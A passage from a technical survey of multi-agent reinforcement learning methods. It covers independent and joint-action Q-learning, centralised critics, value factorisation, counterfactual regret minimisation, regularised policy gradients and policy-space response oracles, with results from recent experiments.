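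| Central critics (MADDPG, MAPPO) | Everything, for the critic; own observations, for the policies | The critic and one policy per player | The same as independent learners, with less noise |
| Value factorisation (QMIX) | Everything, and one reward for the whole team | One utility function per player | The highest team reward |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | The whole game tree, or sampled paths through it | A regret for every action in every situation | A Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, a CCE in others |
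| Regularised policy gradients | Own observations, sometimes with a central critic | The player's own policy, with a pull towards a reference policy | An equilibrium of a game with a bonus for randomness |

The table leaves out three families of methods. Population methods such as PSRO build a set of policies one best response at a time. Mean-field methods replace a large group of players with its average. In opponent-aware methods, a learner accounts for how its play affects what the others learn.

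### Independent learners

An independent learner runs an ordinary single-player algorithm and treats the other players as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning, player i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) of the discounted reward that follows its action aᵢ in state s. After receiving the reward rᵢ and arriving in state s′, it makes the update

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α[rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)]

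where γ is the discount factor, α is a step size and the maximum runs over the player's own actions a′. With a single player, this rule converges to the best policy under mild conditions. With several, the chance of reaching s′ after aᵢ is

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

where the sum runs over the other players' actions and the product over the other players. The game's own transition rule T never changes, but the policies πⱼ do, because the others are learning too. Player i is therefore estimating values in an environment that keeps changing, and the single-player proofs no longer apply.

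Old data can mislead such a learner. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a chess program with a weak opening that works until its opponent learns to counter it. If the program learns from a store of past games, as many Q-learning programs do, it keeps learning from its early wins after the opening has stopped working. Policy-gradient methods usually learn only from games that the current policies have just played, so they adapt faster.

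In independent learning, each update moves a player towards a best response to what the others are doing now, but the players are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, where none can improve by changing only their own strategy. Albrecht and colleagues describe an analysis of independent Q-learners with infinitely small learning steps in games with two players and two actions, where the learners converge in some classes of game but not in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can behave chaotically instead of converging and earn more on average than they would at the equilibrium.

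A major advantage of independent learning is that each player explores only its own actions. In a test by Albrecht and colleagues, two players on an 11-by-11 grid had to collect two items, one of which needed both players. Each independent learner had six actions to explore in every state, while a single controller choosing for both players had 36. The controller learned more slowly, though both methods ended with the same optimal 13-step plan.

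### Solving a small game in every state

Joint-action methods deal with the changing environment by keeping a value for every combination of actions. The entry Qⱼ(s, a) estimates player j's payoff if the players take the joint action a in state s and play an equilibrium from then on. The entries for a given state form the payoff table of a one-shot game, called the stage game. The algorithm solves the stage game to choose actions and estimate the state's value.

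Minimax-Q is the version for two-player zero-sum games. It values a state by the payoff that a player can secure against the worst opponent, which it finds by linear programming. The values converge to the correct ones if the players try every joint action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink suitably. Albrecht and colleagues report the original experiment, a soccer game on a four-by-five grid with a million steps of training:

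| Opponent in the test | Games won by minimax-Q | Games won by independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Hand-written | 53.7% | 76.3% |
| Trained to beat the policy under test | 37.5% | 0% |

Independent Q-learning did better against the hand-written program because its policy happened to exploit the program's weaknesses. But the policy was deterministic, so an opponent trained against it won every game. An exact minimax policy would have won about half of its games against an opponent trained to beat it. Minimax-Q won fewer, so it had not fully converged.

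Nash-Q extends the idea to general-sum games with any number of players. Each learner keeps a table for every player, including the others, and after each move updates all of them:

Qⱼ(s, a) ← Qⱼ(s, a) + α[rⱼ + γ·Nashⱼ(s′) − Qⱼ(s, a)]

Nashⱼ(s′) = Σₐ π₁*(a₁ | s′) · … · πₙ*(aₙ | s′) · Qⱼ(s′, a)

Here π* is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in s′, and Nashⱼ(s′) is player j's payoff in that equilibrium. The learner must therefore observe everyone's rewards. It must also solve an n-player game at every step, with the table-size and computation problems described earlier. With seven players and 21 actions each, every state would need its own table of 12.6 billion payoffs, the size of the single table in the earlier example.

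The convergence proof for Nash-Q also requires a strong condition on the stage games that come up during learning. Either every stage game must have a global optimum, a profile that gives each player its highest payoff in the game, or every stage game must have a saddle point, an equilibrium at which any player's deviation leaves the others better off. All global optima of a game give each player the same payoff, as do all saddle points, so the value passed back doesn't depend on which one the solver finds.

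Battle of the Sexes meets neither condition. Suppose it is the stage game in s′. Its three equilibria give the first friend payoffs of 2, 1 and 2/3, so with γ = 0.9 the same next state can add 1.8, 0.9 or 0.6 to the update. If the solver selects different equilibria on different visits, the update target keeps changing. If the two friends run separate solvers and each solver selects the equilibrium that its own friend prefers, both friends learn a value of 2 for s′, but when they reach it they go to different concerts and receive nothing.

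Correlated-Q uses a correlated equilibrium of the stage game. Linear programming finds one quickly, and a fixed rule, such as taking the one with the highest total payoff, decides which to use when there are several. Albrecht and colleagues know of no general conditions under which this method converges to a correlated equilibrium of the whole game. The players also need a shared signal to act on the result.

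Another problem remains whichever solver is used, because joint-action values may not determine the equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues present a game by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman with two states and a discount factor of 3/4. In the first state only player 1 acts, and can keep the game there, with rewards of (1, 0) for the two players, or send it to the second state, with rewards of (0, 3). In the second state only player 2 acts, and the rewards are (3, 1) for keeping and (0, 0) for sending. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Keeping and sending are then both worth exactly 4 to the player choosing, so the values don't determine these probabilities, which are set to keep the *other* player indifferent. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for any game of this kind there is another with the same joint-action values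 and a different equilibrium.

### Central critics with separate policies

Actor-critic methods use the critic only in training, so it can take in the full state and every player's actions, which no player will have in play. Each policy takes in only its own player's observations. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) gives every player its own critic, Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), trained on that player's own reward, so players can have different or even opposed aims. Each policy outputs an action directly and is adjusted to raise the critic's estimate, with the other players' actions held fixed. Because the critic takes all players' actions as input, it can account for changes in reward that come from other players changing their policies. Future rewards still depend on everyone's policies, so the critic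 must be updated as those policies change.

MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) is simpler. It trains the policies with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much a policy can change in one update, and its critic estimates only the value of the state. Researchers developed it for teams with a common reward. In a game where rewards differ, the critic must estimate a separate value for each player.

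A critic that scores every joint action would need an output for each of the mⁿ combinations. Albrecht and colleagues avoid this by feeding in the other players' actions as inputs, which leaves one output for each of the player's own actions. COMA, a method for teams, uses such a critic to estimate each player's contribution. It takes the value of the joint action and subtracts the average value that the player's own policy would have produced with the other players' actions unchanged. In practice, the estimates were noisy and training was unstable.

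Baselines and better critics do not change the solution that the updates aim for. Subtracting a baseline such as COMA's leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, and a better critic only makes the gradient less noisy. In matching pennies, two players with a perfect critic would know exactly which side of the coin currently has the higher expected payoff, but their strategies would still cycle around the equilibrium.

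### Factored values look for a team optimum

When all players receive the same reward, a single controller for the whole team would have to choose among all joint actions. Value factorisation avoids this by splitting the team's value function into one utility per player, Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ), where oᵢ is what player i observes. If each player picks the action with its own highest utility, the resulting joint action must be the one with the highest team value. The simplest way to ensure this is to define the team value as the sum of the utilities. QMIX can represent more team value functions than a sum can, because it combines the utilities with a small network whose weights depend on the state and requires only that the team value never fall when one player's utility rises.

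The method can be very efficient, but it maximises the players' total payoff rather than looking for an equilibrium of a general-sum game. Suppose a researcher trains two players on the sum of their payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. The team gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. QMIX can represent these values exactly, and it will teach both players to cooperate. That is the best outcome for the pair, but each player could gain 2 by defecting, so the total gap is 4. In an economy of firms and households, the same procedure would compute something closer to a planner's solution than to market behaviour.

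These methods are not guaranteed to find even the team optimum. Albrecht and colleagues use a common-reward game called Climbing, in which two players each choose A, B or C. Both get 11 if they match on A, 7 if they match on B and 5 if they match on C. Both lose 30 if one picks A and the other picks B. They get 6 if the row player picks C and the column player picks B, and 0 for every other combination. If the players try every combination equally often, the best additive fit gives both of them the highest utility for C, so they get 5 instead of 11. QMIX's rule cannot represent these payoffs either, since the row player should prefer A to C when the column player picks A, and C to A when the column player picks B.

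### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) comes from research on poker. A poker player cannot tell apart deals that differ only in the opponents' hidden cards, so they have to act the same way in all of them. A set of positions that look the same to a player is called an information set. CFR runs a separate no-regret learner in each information set and repeats the following steps.

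First it computes what each action a would be worth in each information set I, given everyone's current strategies:

vᵢ(I, a) = Σₕ P₋ᵢ(h) · uᵢ(h, a)

The sum runs over the positions h in I. P₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the cards and the *other* players' moves lead to h, and uᵢ(h, a) is player i's expected payoff if it plays a there. The formula is called "counterfactual" because it leaves out player i's own probability of reaching h, which lets the player learn what it is missing in situations it currently avoids.

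CFR then updates a running total for each action by adding vᵢ(I, a) minus the average value of the current strategy in I. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals are −3 for folding, 2 for calling and 6 for raising, the player calls a quarter of the time, raises three quarters of the time and never folds.

The method works because a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets in its information sets, so keeping each of these small keeps the overall regret small. In three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, a player can therefore keep 40 running totals instead of comparing a million deterministic policies. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium by the theorem of the previous section. With three or more players, the method guarantees only a CCE, which is weaker.

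CFR is very accurate when a computer can go through the whole game. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, ran several versions on games with up to 27 million information sets. In a hidden-move version of the board game Hex, the original CFR had an exploitability of 0.030 after 512 rounds, and a version that gives less weight to old regrets had 0.001. Fictitious play, an older method in which players respond to the average of past play, had 0.193. (The paper defines exploitability as the average of the two players' deviation gains, but the formula in its appendix omits the division by two, so these figures may be sums.)

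Some games are too large to go through in full. Fan and Farina give Stratego and the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu as examples, because they have too much hidden information, too many actions and too many moves. Programs can sample paths instead, but they must then multiply each sampled result by one over the probability of its path. If a player makes 20 moves and samples each with probability 1/3, this weight is about 3.5 billion. Neural networks learn badly from numbers this large. A later method called ESCHER avoids the weights, but it has to gather data with a fixed random policy, which seldom reaches the situations that matter.

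### Regularised policy gradients

Policy-gradient self-play scales well and needs only sampled play, but on its own it tends to cycle or diverge, even in two-player zero-sum games. Regularised versions add a force that holds the policy back. The clearest example is magnetic mirror descent, or MMD, whose update in each information set is

πₜ₊₁ = the π that maximises E[q(a)] − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, πₜ)

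Here q(a) is the value of action a under current play. KL(π, ρ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)) measures how far π is from a reference policy ρ, also called the magnet, and is zero when they are the same. The update raises the expected value, pulls the policy towards the reference with strength α, and keeps the new policy close to the old one, with η as the step size. If ρ gives all m actions equal probability, then KL(π, ρ) = log m − H(π), where H is the entropy, a measure of randomness, so pulling towards the uniform policy is equivalent to adding a bonus for randomness.

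Rudolph and colleagues point out that PPO already has all these parts. It raises expected value, usually includes an entropy bonus, and limits the size of each update by clipping, which removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction.

The maximisation has a solution in closed form:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(η·q(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

Matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, shows how the pull damps cycling. Write x for the logarithm of the odds that the first player shows heads, and y for the same quantity for the second player. At the equilibrium both are zero. Close to it, heads is worth about y more than tails to the first player, who wants to match, and about x less to the second, who does not. With a uniform reference policy the update becomes

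x ← (x + ηy)/(1 + αη)

y ← (y − ηx)/(1 + αη)

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²)/(1 + αη). With η = 0.1 and no pull (α = 0), the distance grows by 0.5% per step, and the players spiral outwards. With α = 0.1, it shrinks by 0.5% per step and falls below 1% of its initial value after a thousand steps. A modest inward pull is enough because the players' pursuit of each other moves them sideways around the equilibrium.

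The price is a bias. The learners now approach a quantal response equilibrium, which in matching pennies happens to be the Nash equilibrium but in most games is not. In a one-shot game the bias has a simple limit. At an equilibrium with the bonus, no player prefers a fixed action b, which earns no bonus:

uᵢ(σ) + α·H(σᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ)

Since entropy is at most log m, no player can gain more than α log m by deviating. With nine actions and α = 0.05, that is 0.11. This bound holds for any number of players, but it grows in sequential games, where players collect the entropy bonus at every move. The damping is less general, as we saw from the exploration threshold of Hussain and colleagues.

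One common way to reduce the bias is to lower α during training. Another is to update the reference policy to follow the learner's policy, so that the pull fades as the learner settles. R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, does this by replacing the reference policy at intervals.

*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can reach a regularised Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Earlier proofs relied on the counterfactual values of CFR, which ordinary policy gradients do not use. "Best-iterate" convergence means that some policy reached during training gets close to the equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than one for the final policy. These guarantees do not hold with neural networks. *A Survey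 of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside small tabular problems, and sensitivity to settings, among the method's main weaknesses.

### What the experiments of 2025 and 2026 found

These papers measure deviation gains only in two-player zero-sum games, so their results may not carry over to an economy with many different participants.

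Rudolph and colleagues tested the belief that ordinary policy gradients fail in games with hidden information. They wrote fast, exact calculations of exploitability for Liar's Dice and for two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players do not see each other's moves. They compared three general policy-gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG, and MMD) with R-NaD, ESCHER, PSRO and NFSP, a neural form of fictitious play. They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, with three random seeds per setting, then reran the best five with ten new seeds. This came to about 7,000 runs of ten million steps each.

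The three general methods did best, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases, PSRO mostly did badly, and ESCHER did badly everywhere. The paper attributes the older belief partly to poor settings. The best entropy coefficients, which set the size of the entropy bonus, were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01.

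The comparison is tilted toward the policy-gradient methods. The search for their settings started from an entropy coefficient of 0.05, which earlier work had found to be good, whereas the search for NFSP started from settings used for Leduc poker, a game with 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues stress that they tried only one version of each rival method, that four of the five games resemble one another, and that all the methods still seemed to be improving when training stopped.

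The winners were also far from equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD code, they estimated its exploitability at about 0.20 in the Hex variant where a blocked move costs the player its turn. This means a perfect opponent would win about 60% of decisive games against it. The improved CFR reached 0.001 in the same game, but it had to go through the entire game on every iteration.

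Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, looked at what happens when most actions are bad. A uniform reference policy pulls towards every action equally, including hopeless ones. Their method pulls instead towards a moving average of the network's own past weights. If θ stands for the current weights and θ_mag for the average, the training loss is

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[KL(π_θmag, π_θ)]

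and after each pass over the data θ_mag ← (1 − τ)θ_mag + τθ, with a small τ. As the policy abandons a bad action, the average slowly abandons it too, and the pull on the remaining actions can stay at full strength.

They tested this on biased rock-paper-scissors, four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game) and Kuhn poker, each in three forms. The "forfeit" form adds an action that is worse than any normal outcome. In the "control" form, a player must also walk across a small grid to a particular square to carry out its choice, and forfeits if it arrives late. In the control form of rock-paper-scissors, at most 18 of the 625 move sequences are useful. The table below shows exploitability, the average of the two players' deviation gains, over 24 runs. Two baselines with a uniform reference policy reduced the pull on different schedules, and the table includes only the better one.

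| Game | Uniform reference | EMAgnet, final policy | EMAgnet, averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, forfeit | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Goofspiel, forfeit | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Kuhn poker, forfeit | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, control | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
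| Goofspiel, control | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker, control | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

EMAgnet had a statistically significant advantage in every game except plain rock-paper-scissors. Its lead was largest in control Goofspiel, where the averaged policy had about a quarter of the baseline's exploitability. The comparison is fairly convincing because each method got the same search effort (700 settings with three seeds). But the underlying games are all tiny, and no method got exploitability below 0.24 even in plain rock-paper-scissors, which has three actions.

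Exploration remains a weak point of the whole family. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, start some training games from positions recorded in competent play, so that the learners don't first have to discover how to reach them. In long games this lowered exploitability for the same amount of computing, but it can shift the equilibrium. In poker, for example, if the recorded positions came mostly from strong hands, a learner would expect strong hands too often. To correct for this, the researchers give the policy an extra input that marks whether a game began normally or from a recording, so that it can behave differently in the two cases. They then evaluate only how it plays games that began normally.

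Fan and Farina found a different obstacle, in the way PPO estimates an action's advantage. The usual estimator adds up the surprises that follow the action:

Âₜ = Σₖ (λγ)ᵏ · δₜ₊ₖ, with δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and V is the critic's estimate of a state's value. Suppose that the first player in matching pennies shows heads and the second, who cannot see it, chooses at random. Heads has an advantage of exactly zero, but with λ = 1 the estimate is +1 or −1, depending on the second player's coin, even if the critic is perfect. In most single-player problems this noise fades as the policy becomes deterministic. At an equilibrium the players often go on randomising, so the noise stays. It also accumulates over all later moves by all players, which suggests that it should matter more as the number of players grows, though nobody has tested this.

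Their solution is a central critic that estimates Q(s, a) for each action. The estimator replaces the second V in each surprise with Q(sₜ, aₜ), computes V as the average of Q weighted by the policy's probabilities, and adds Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) as a first term. If the critic is perfect, every surprise is zero and the noise vanishes. Otherwise, the critic's errors introduce noise of their own. The method has to list all available actions at each move, so for Dou Dizhu they split each play into smaller steps, which cut the maximum number of actions to choose from at once from 27,472 to 35.

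The resulting algorithm, VRPO, had more than 15% lower exploitability than independent PPO, MAPPO, MMD and PPG in Liar's Dice and the two hidden-move games in which a blocked move uses up the player's turn. Exploitability here is again the average of two players' gains, and each result comes from five seeds. VRPO needed about 5% more computation. In two-player no-limit poker, where nobody can compute exploitability exactly, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the program Slumbot over a million hands, which Fan and Farina do not regard as a decisive win.

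Dou Dizhu is the only game with more than two players on which VRPO was tested. One landlord plays against two peasants, who win or lose together. Over 100,000 deals, each played with the roles exchanged, VRPO beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by 0.152 ± 0.004 points per deal, with a base stake of 2 points for the landlord and 1 for each peasant. It overtook PerfectDou after about 40% as much training. This is good evidence of strong play, but it does not show how close the three policies are to an equilibrium, because Fan and Farina did not measure how much any one player could gain by switching to a best response.

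## How do population methods build an equilibrium from best responses?

In ordinary self-play, each player has one current policy, and every update overwrites it. A learner can therefore forget how to beat an opponent it used to beat, which is part of why play cycles. Population methods keep the old policies, train each new policy as a best response to a mixture of the stored ones, and look for an equilibrium among the mixtures.

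### Fictitious play and Shapley's cycle

The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player assumes that the others will go on choosing actions with the same frequencies as in the past, and plays a best response to those frequencies. If σ̄ᵢᵗ holds the frequencies of player i's actions over the first t rounds, and bᵢ is its best response to the others' frequencies, then

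σ̄ᵢᵗ⁺¹ = σ̄ᵢᵗ + (bᵢ − σ̄ᵢᵗ)/(t + 1)

If the frequencies settle, they form a Nash equilibrium. They do settle in two-player zero-sum games, as Robinson proved in 1951, and in potential games. In 1964 Shapley published a general-sum game in which they don't. The row player chooses a, b or c, and the column player chooses A, B or C:

| Choices | Row player gets | Column player gets |
|---|---|---|
| (a, A), (b, B) or (c, C) | 0 | 0 |
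| (a, B), (b, C) or (c, A) | 2 | 1 |
| (a, C), (b, A) or (c, B) | 1 | 2 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random, which gives each an expected payoff of 1. Suppose they start at (a, B). The column player would do better with C, so play moves to (a, C). The row player then prefers b, so play moves to (b, C), then to (b, A), (c, A), (c, B) and back to (a, B). Each player responds to the whole history, so switching takes longer as the history grows. Solving for the switching times shows that each run of the same action pair eventually lasts about 2.5 times as long as the one before. By the time a run ends, it makes up about 60% of all the rounds so far, so the frequencies keep oscillating and never converge. The players' payoffs add up to 3 in every round of the cycle, compared with 2 at the equilibrium.

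### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play needs a best response in every round, which is easy to find in a three-by-three table and hard in poker. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to approximate it. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with one random policy per player and repeats four steps:

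1. Simulate every combination of stored policies that has no entry yet, and record each player's average payoff. The resulting table is the empirical game, in which choosing an "action" means playing a whole policy from start to finish.
2. Solve this small game for a mixture σᵢ over each player's stored policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents who draw one of their stored policies from their mixtures at the start of every game. The opponents don't learn, so this is a single-player problem.
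4. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 1.

In rock-paper-scissors, storing earlier policies keeps the search from cycling. Both players start with rock, and each trains paper as a best response. When the game is restricted to rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper, so each trains scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium plays each with probability one third. No new policy can improve on it, so the search ends. A player who responded only to the opponent's latest policy would go from scissors back to rock and repeat the cycle indefinitely.

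Several older methods differ from PSRO only in step 2. Fictitious play puts equal weight on all earlier policies, independent learning puts all the weight on the policy still in training, and double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game as the weights.

With a Nash solver, the search ends at a Nash equilibrium of the full game. At a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game, no player can gain by switching to a stored policy, so any best response that does gain must be new. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so eventually no best response gains, and the mixtures are then a Nash equilibrium of the full game. This proof assumes exact best responses, and in the worst case the search stores every deterministic policy in the game.

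This proof does not require two players or a zero-sum game. However, it assumes that the empirical game's payoff table can be filled in and the game solved, and both steps become harder with more players.

### Choosing a solver for more than two players

Linear programming easily solves a two-player zero-sum empirical game. In other games, finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, even when the table is small, though some researchers try descent on the players' deviation gains. The empirical game may also have several equilibria, and which one the solver returns determines what the next policies learn. If two friends have stored policies for going to Bach and for going to Stravinsky, and the solver returns the equilibrium in which both choose Bach, each new policy trains only against a friend who goes to Bach. Lanctot and colleagues warned that such responses overfit to one equilibrium.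 They mixed in uniform exploration so that every stored policy kept a minimum share of the training games. Of the amounts they tried in two-player Leduc poker, 40% gave the smallest total gap.

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) avoids having to choose among Nash equilibria by using α-Rank instead. α-Rank draws an arrow from one combination of policies to another if a single player would gain by making the switch. It then follows a random walk along the arrows, with a tiny chance of stepping backwards, and returns the share of time the walk spends at each combination. This result is unique. In Shapley's game, the arrows lead away from the three combinations where both players get zero and form a cycle through the other six, so α-Rank returns that cycle as its solution, with probability 1/6 on each of the six.

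α-Rank does not fit well with ordinary best responses. Muller and colleagues constructed a symmetric zero-sum game in which action X beats each of four other actions by a tiny margin ε, while those four beat one another by much larger amounts. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose X. Starting from one of the four, PSRO with α-Rank adds the other three and stops. Its last mixture leaves one of the four actions with a large expected gain, which hides the small, certain gain from X. A Nash mixture over the same four actions would have exposed X, because none of the four could gain anything against it.

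Their remedy is a "preference-based" best response, which maximises how often a switch would raise the player's payoff, regardless of the size of the gain. X then scores 1 and its nearest rival 1/2. If the search may add only policies it has not stored yet, it is certain to find every policy in at least one of the cycles or resting points where the walk can end up. Without that restriction, it finds none in some games with separate populations.

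In experiments with three- to five-player Kuhn poker, α-Rank reduced the total gap about as fast as projected replicator dynamics, and in three-player Leduc poker it was the fastest method. Projected replicator dynamics is an approximate Nash solver that shifts weight towards policies earning more than the average. These runs used ordinary best responses, so the guarantee did not cover them, and α-Rank is not designed to make the total gap small.

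### Joint PSRO

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, changed the target to a CCE or a correlated equilibrium, both of which are easy to compute from the empirical game's table, however many players it has. In joint PSRO the solver returns one distribution σ over combinations of policies. For the CCE version, player i's new policy is

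argmax over π of Σ σ(π₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(π, π₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other players' combinations π₋ᵢ. This looks like the PSRO rule, but the opponents now draw their policies together. If σ always pairs an aggressive second player with a cautious third, the first player never trains against two aggressive ones. The correlated version trains a separate response for every policy πᵢ that σ might recommend to player i, and replaces σ(π₋ᵢ) with σ(π₋ᵢ | πᵢ).

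The search converges to an equilibrium of the chosen kind in the full game, for any number of players and any payoffs. The proof is the same as for PSRO with a Nash solver, because any response that gains against σ must be new and there are only finitely many responses. The solver is now tractable, but the search still takes exponential time in the worst case.

A game usually has infinitely many CCEs, so the solver still has to pick one. Marris and colleagues proposed the one with the largest Gini impurity, 1 − Σ σ(π)², which is always unique and spreads probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. In their example, two drivers meet at a junction and each either goes or waits. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/11, so both wait about 83% of the time and occasionally they crash. Adding the requirement that every deviation lose as much as possible gives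 a fair coin toss over who goes first.

They tested joint PSRO on small games with exact best responses:

- In three-player Kuhn poker, several solvers reached a CCE to within numerical accuracy.
- In Trade Comm, a two-player game of finding a compatible trade, the CCE solvers reached the best possible payoff while the traditional PSRO solvers did not.
- In Sheriff, a game between a smuggler and an inspector who takes bribes, joint PSRO found the highest total payoff that any CCE allows.

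Only the first has more than two players, and its players need a shared random draw before the game begins, like the two friends' coin.

### What asymmetry costs

Every solver described so far starts from a completed payoff table. As with the Diplomacy programs, the table's size depends on how alike the players are. In PSRO, symmetry reduces the table's size this much only if the players also share one population of policies.

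The table fills up gradually, but the last policy is the most expensive. The right-hand column below assumes 1,000 games per combination.

| Seven players, ten policies each | Combinations in the table | New ones when the tenth policy arrives | Games for that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players differ | 10,000,000 | 5,217,031 | 5.2 billion |
| Types of three and four, each with a shared population | 157,300 | 75,625 | 76 million |
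| Symmetric, one shared population | 11,440 | 5,005 | 5 million |

If each game takes a millisecond, the step in the top row takes 60 days and the step in the bottom row takes under an hour and a half.

*Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of games needed for this simulation with the number needed for training. With four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per combination, the last round of simulation takes 3.4 million games, while training one best response takes around 10,000. That round therefore takes about 86 times as many games as training all four best responses. With seven different players, the ratio is about 75,000 to one if each best response takes the same number of games to train.

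### Doing without the full table

When players are interchangeable, a smaller game can approximate the full one. Wellman and colleagues describe several such "player reductions". In the simplest, hierarchical reduction, each player in the smaller game controls an equal-sized block of players in the full game. A deviation then moves the whole block, whereas equilibrium concerns deviations by a single player. In deviation-preserving reduction, each player controls only itself and treats the others as a few blocks, so a deviation moves one player. For example, a game with seven symmetric players and ten policies can be reduced to three players, each facing two blocks of three, which cuts the number of policy combinations to simulate from 11,440 to 550. The approximation can be arbitrarily bad, though it has been reasonably accurate in a range of natural games. It extends to games with types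 by grouping players within each type, but it can't shrink a game in which every player differs.

Another approach learns the mixture from sampled play. In Lanctot and colleagues' parallel form of PSRO, each player keeps a running average of how well each of its stored policies has done in sampled games, and shifts its mixture towards the better ones. These "decoupled" solvers need 70 running averages for seven players with ten policies each, whether or not the players are alike. The averages are noisy and go out of date whenever another player's mixture changes. In two- and three-player Leduc poker, both this version and ordinary PSRO improved faster at first than NFSP, the neural form of fictitious play, but NFSP ended with a smaller total gap. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this is because a PSRO player randomises once, when it draws a policy for the whole game, whereas NFSP learns an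 average strategy that can randomise accurately at each decision.

Policies trained as separate networks each have to relearn basic skills. To avoid this, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, put all the players' policies into one network, with a short learned code that selects which policy to play. Training new policies in a shared network can, however, alter old ones. Suppose player 1 publicly picks a direction and player 2 earns a reward for picking a different one. While player 1 always goes left, training fixes player 2's behaviour only after "left". Later updates can change what player 2 does after "right", so that policies that were best responses to the old behaviour no longer are. Their algorithm, NeuPL-JPSRO, therefore freezes a copy of the network in each round and penalises the new network for departing from it on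 old policies. If the new network reproduced the old policies exactly, the method would be joint PSRO and would inherit its convergence to a CCE, but real networks reproduce them only approximately. The researchers confirmed convergence on small games with exact solvers, then ran the method on simulated robot control and a capture-the-flag game, where no exact check is possible.

A neural network can also replace the solver. *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (Marris, Gemp and colleagues, 2022) trains one that takes a whole payoff table and outputs an approximate Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, chosen by a fixed selection rule. This makes step 2 fast but does not reduce the computation needed for step 1.

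No solver seems to be best throughout a run. In *Self-adaptive PSRO*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested solvers on two-player zero-sum games. Equal weights on all policies did best early on but then got stuck at a high total gap, and switching solvers partway through beat staying with one. They trained a model to choose the weights on several solvers during the run.

### What 2025 and 2026 have added

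The result most relevant to many asymmetric players comes from an automated search. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model rewrite the code of the PSRO solver again and again, and kept the versions that ended with the lowest exploitability, meaning the average of the players' deviation gains. They then stripped the winner down to a simple rule, PM-PSRO. For each player, the solver computes the payoff uₖ of every stored policy k against the others' current mixtures and subtracts the plain average over the player's K policies:

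gₖ = uₖ − (1/K) Σⱼ uⱼ

The solver then treats gₖ as the regret in CFR's update and returns the average mixture over all steps. The only change to the update is that the baseline is the plain average instead of the payoff of the current mixture. The solver also takes more steps as the population grows.

The PM-PSRO experiments used random games with three, four and five players and 20 to 100 actions each, with 1,000 games per setting. Each player's payoffs were drawn separately and then shifted so that they summed to zero, which made the players asymmetric. Equal weighting, α-Rank, projected replicator dynamics and ordinary regret matching all stopped improving before the halfway point. PM-PSRO and the more complicated method it derives from kept improving and ended closer to equilibrium in every setting. This is good evidence that the choice of solver matters a great deal in games with more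 than two players, and that the standard solvers left much room for improvement.

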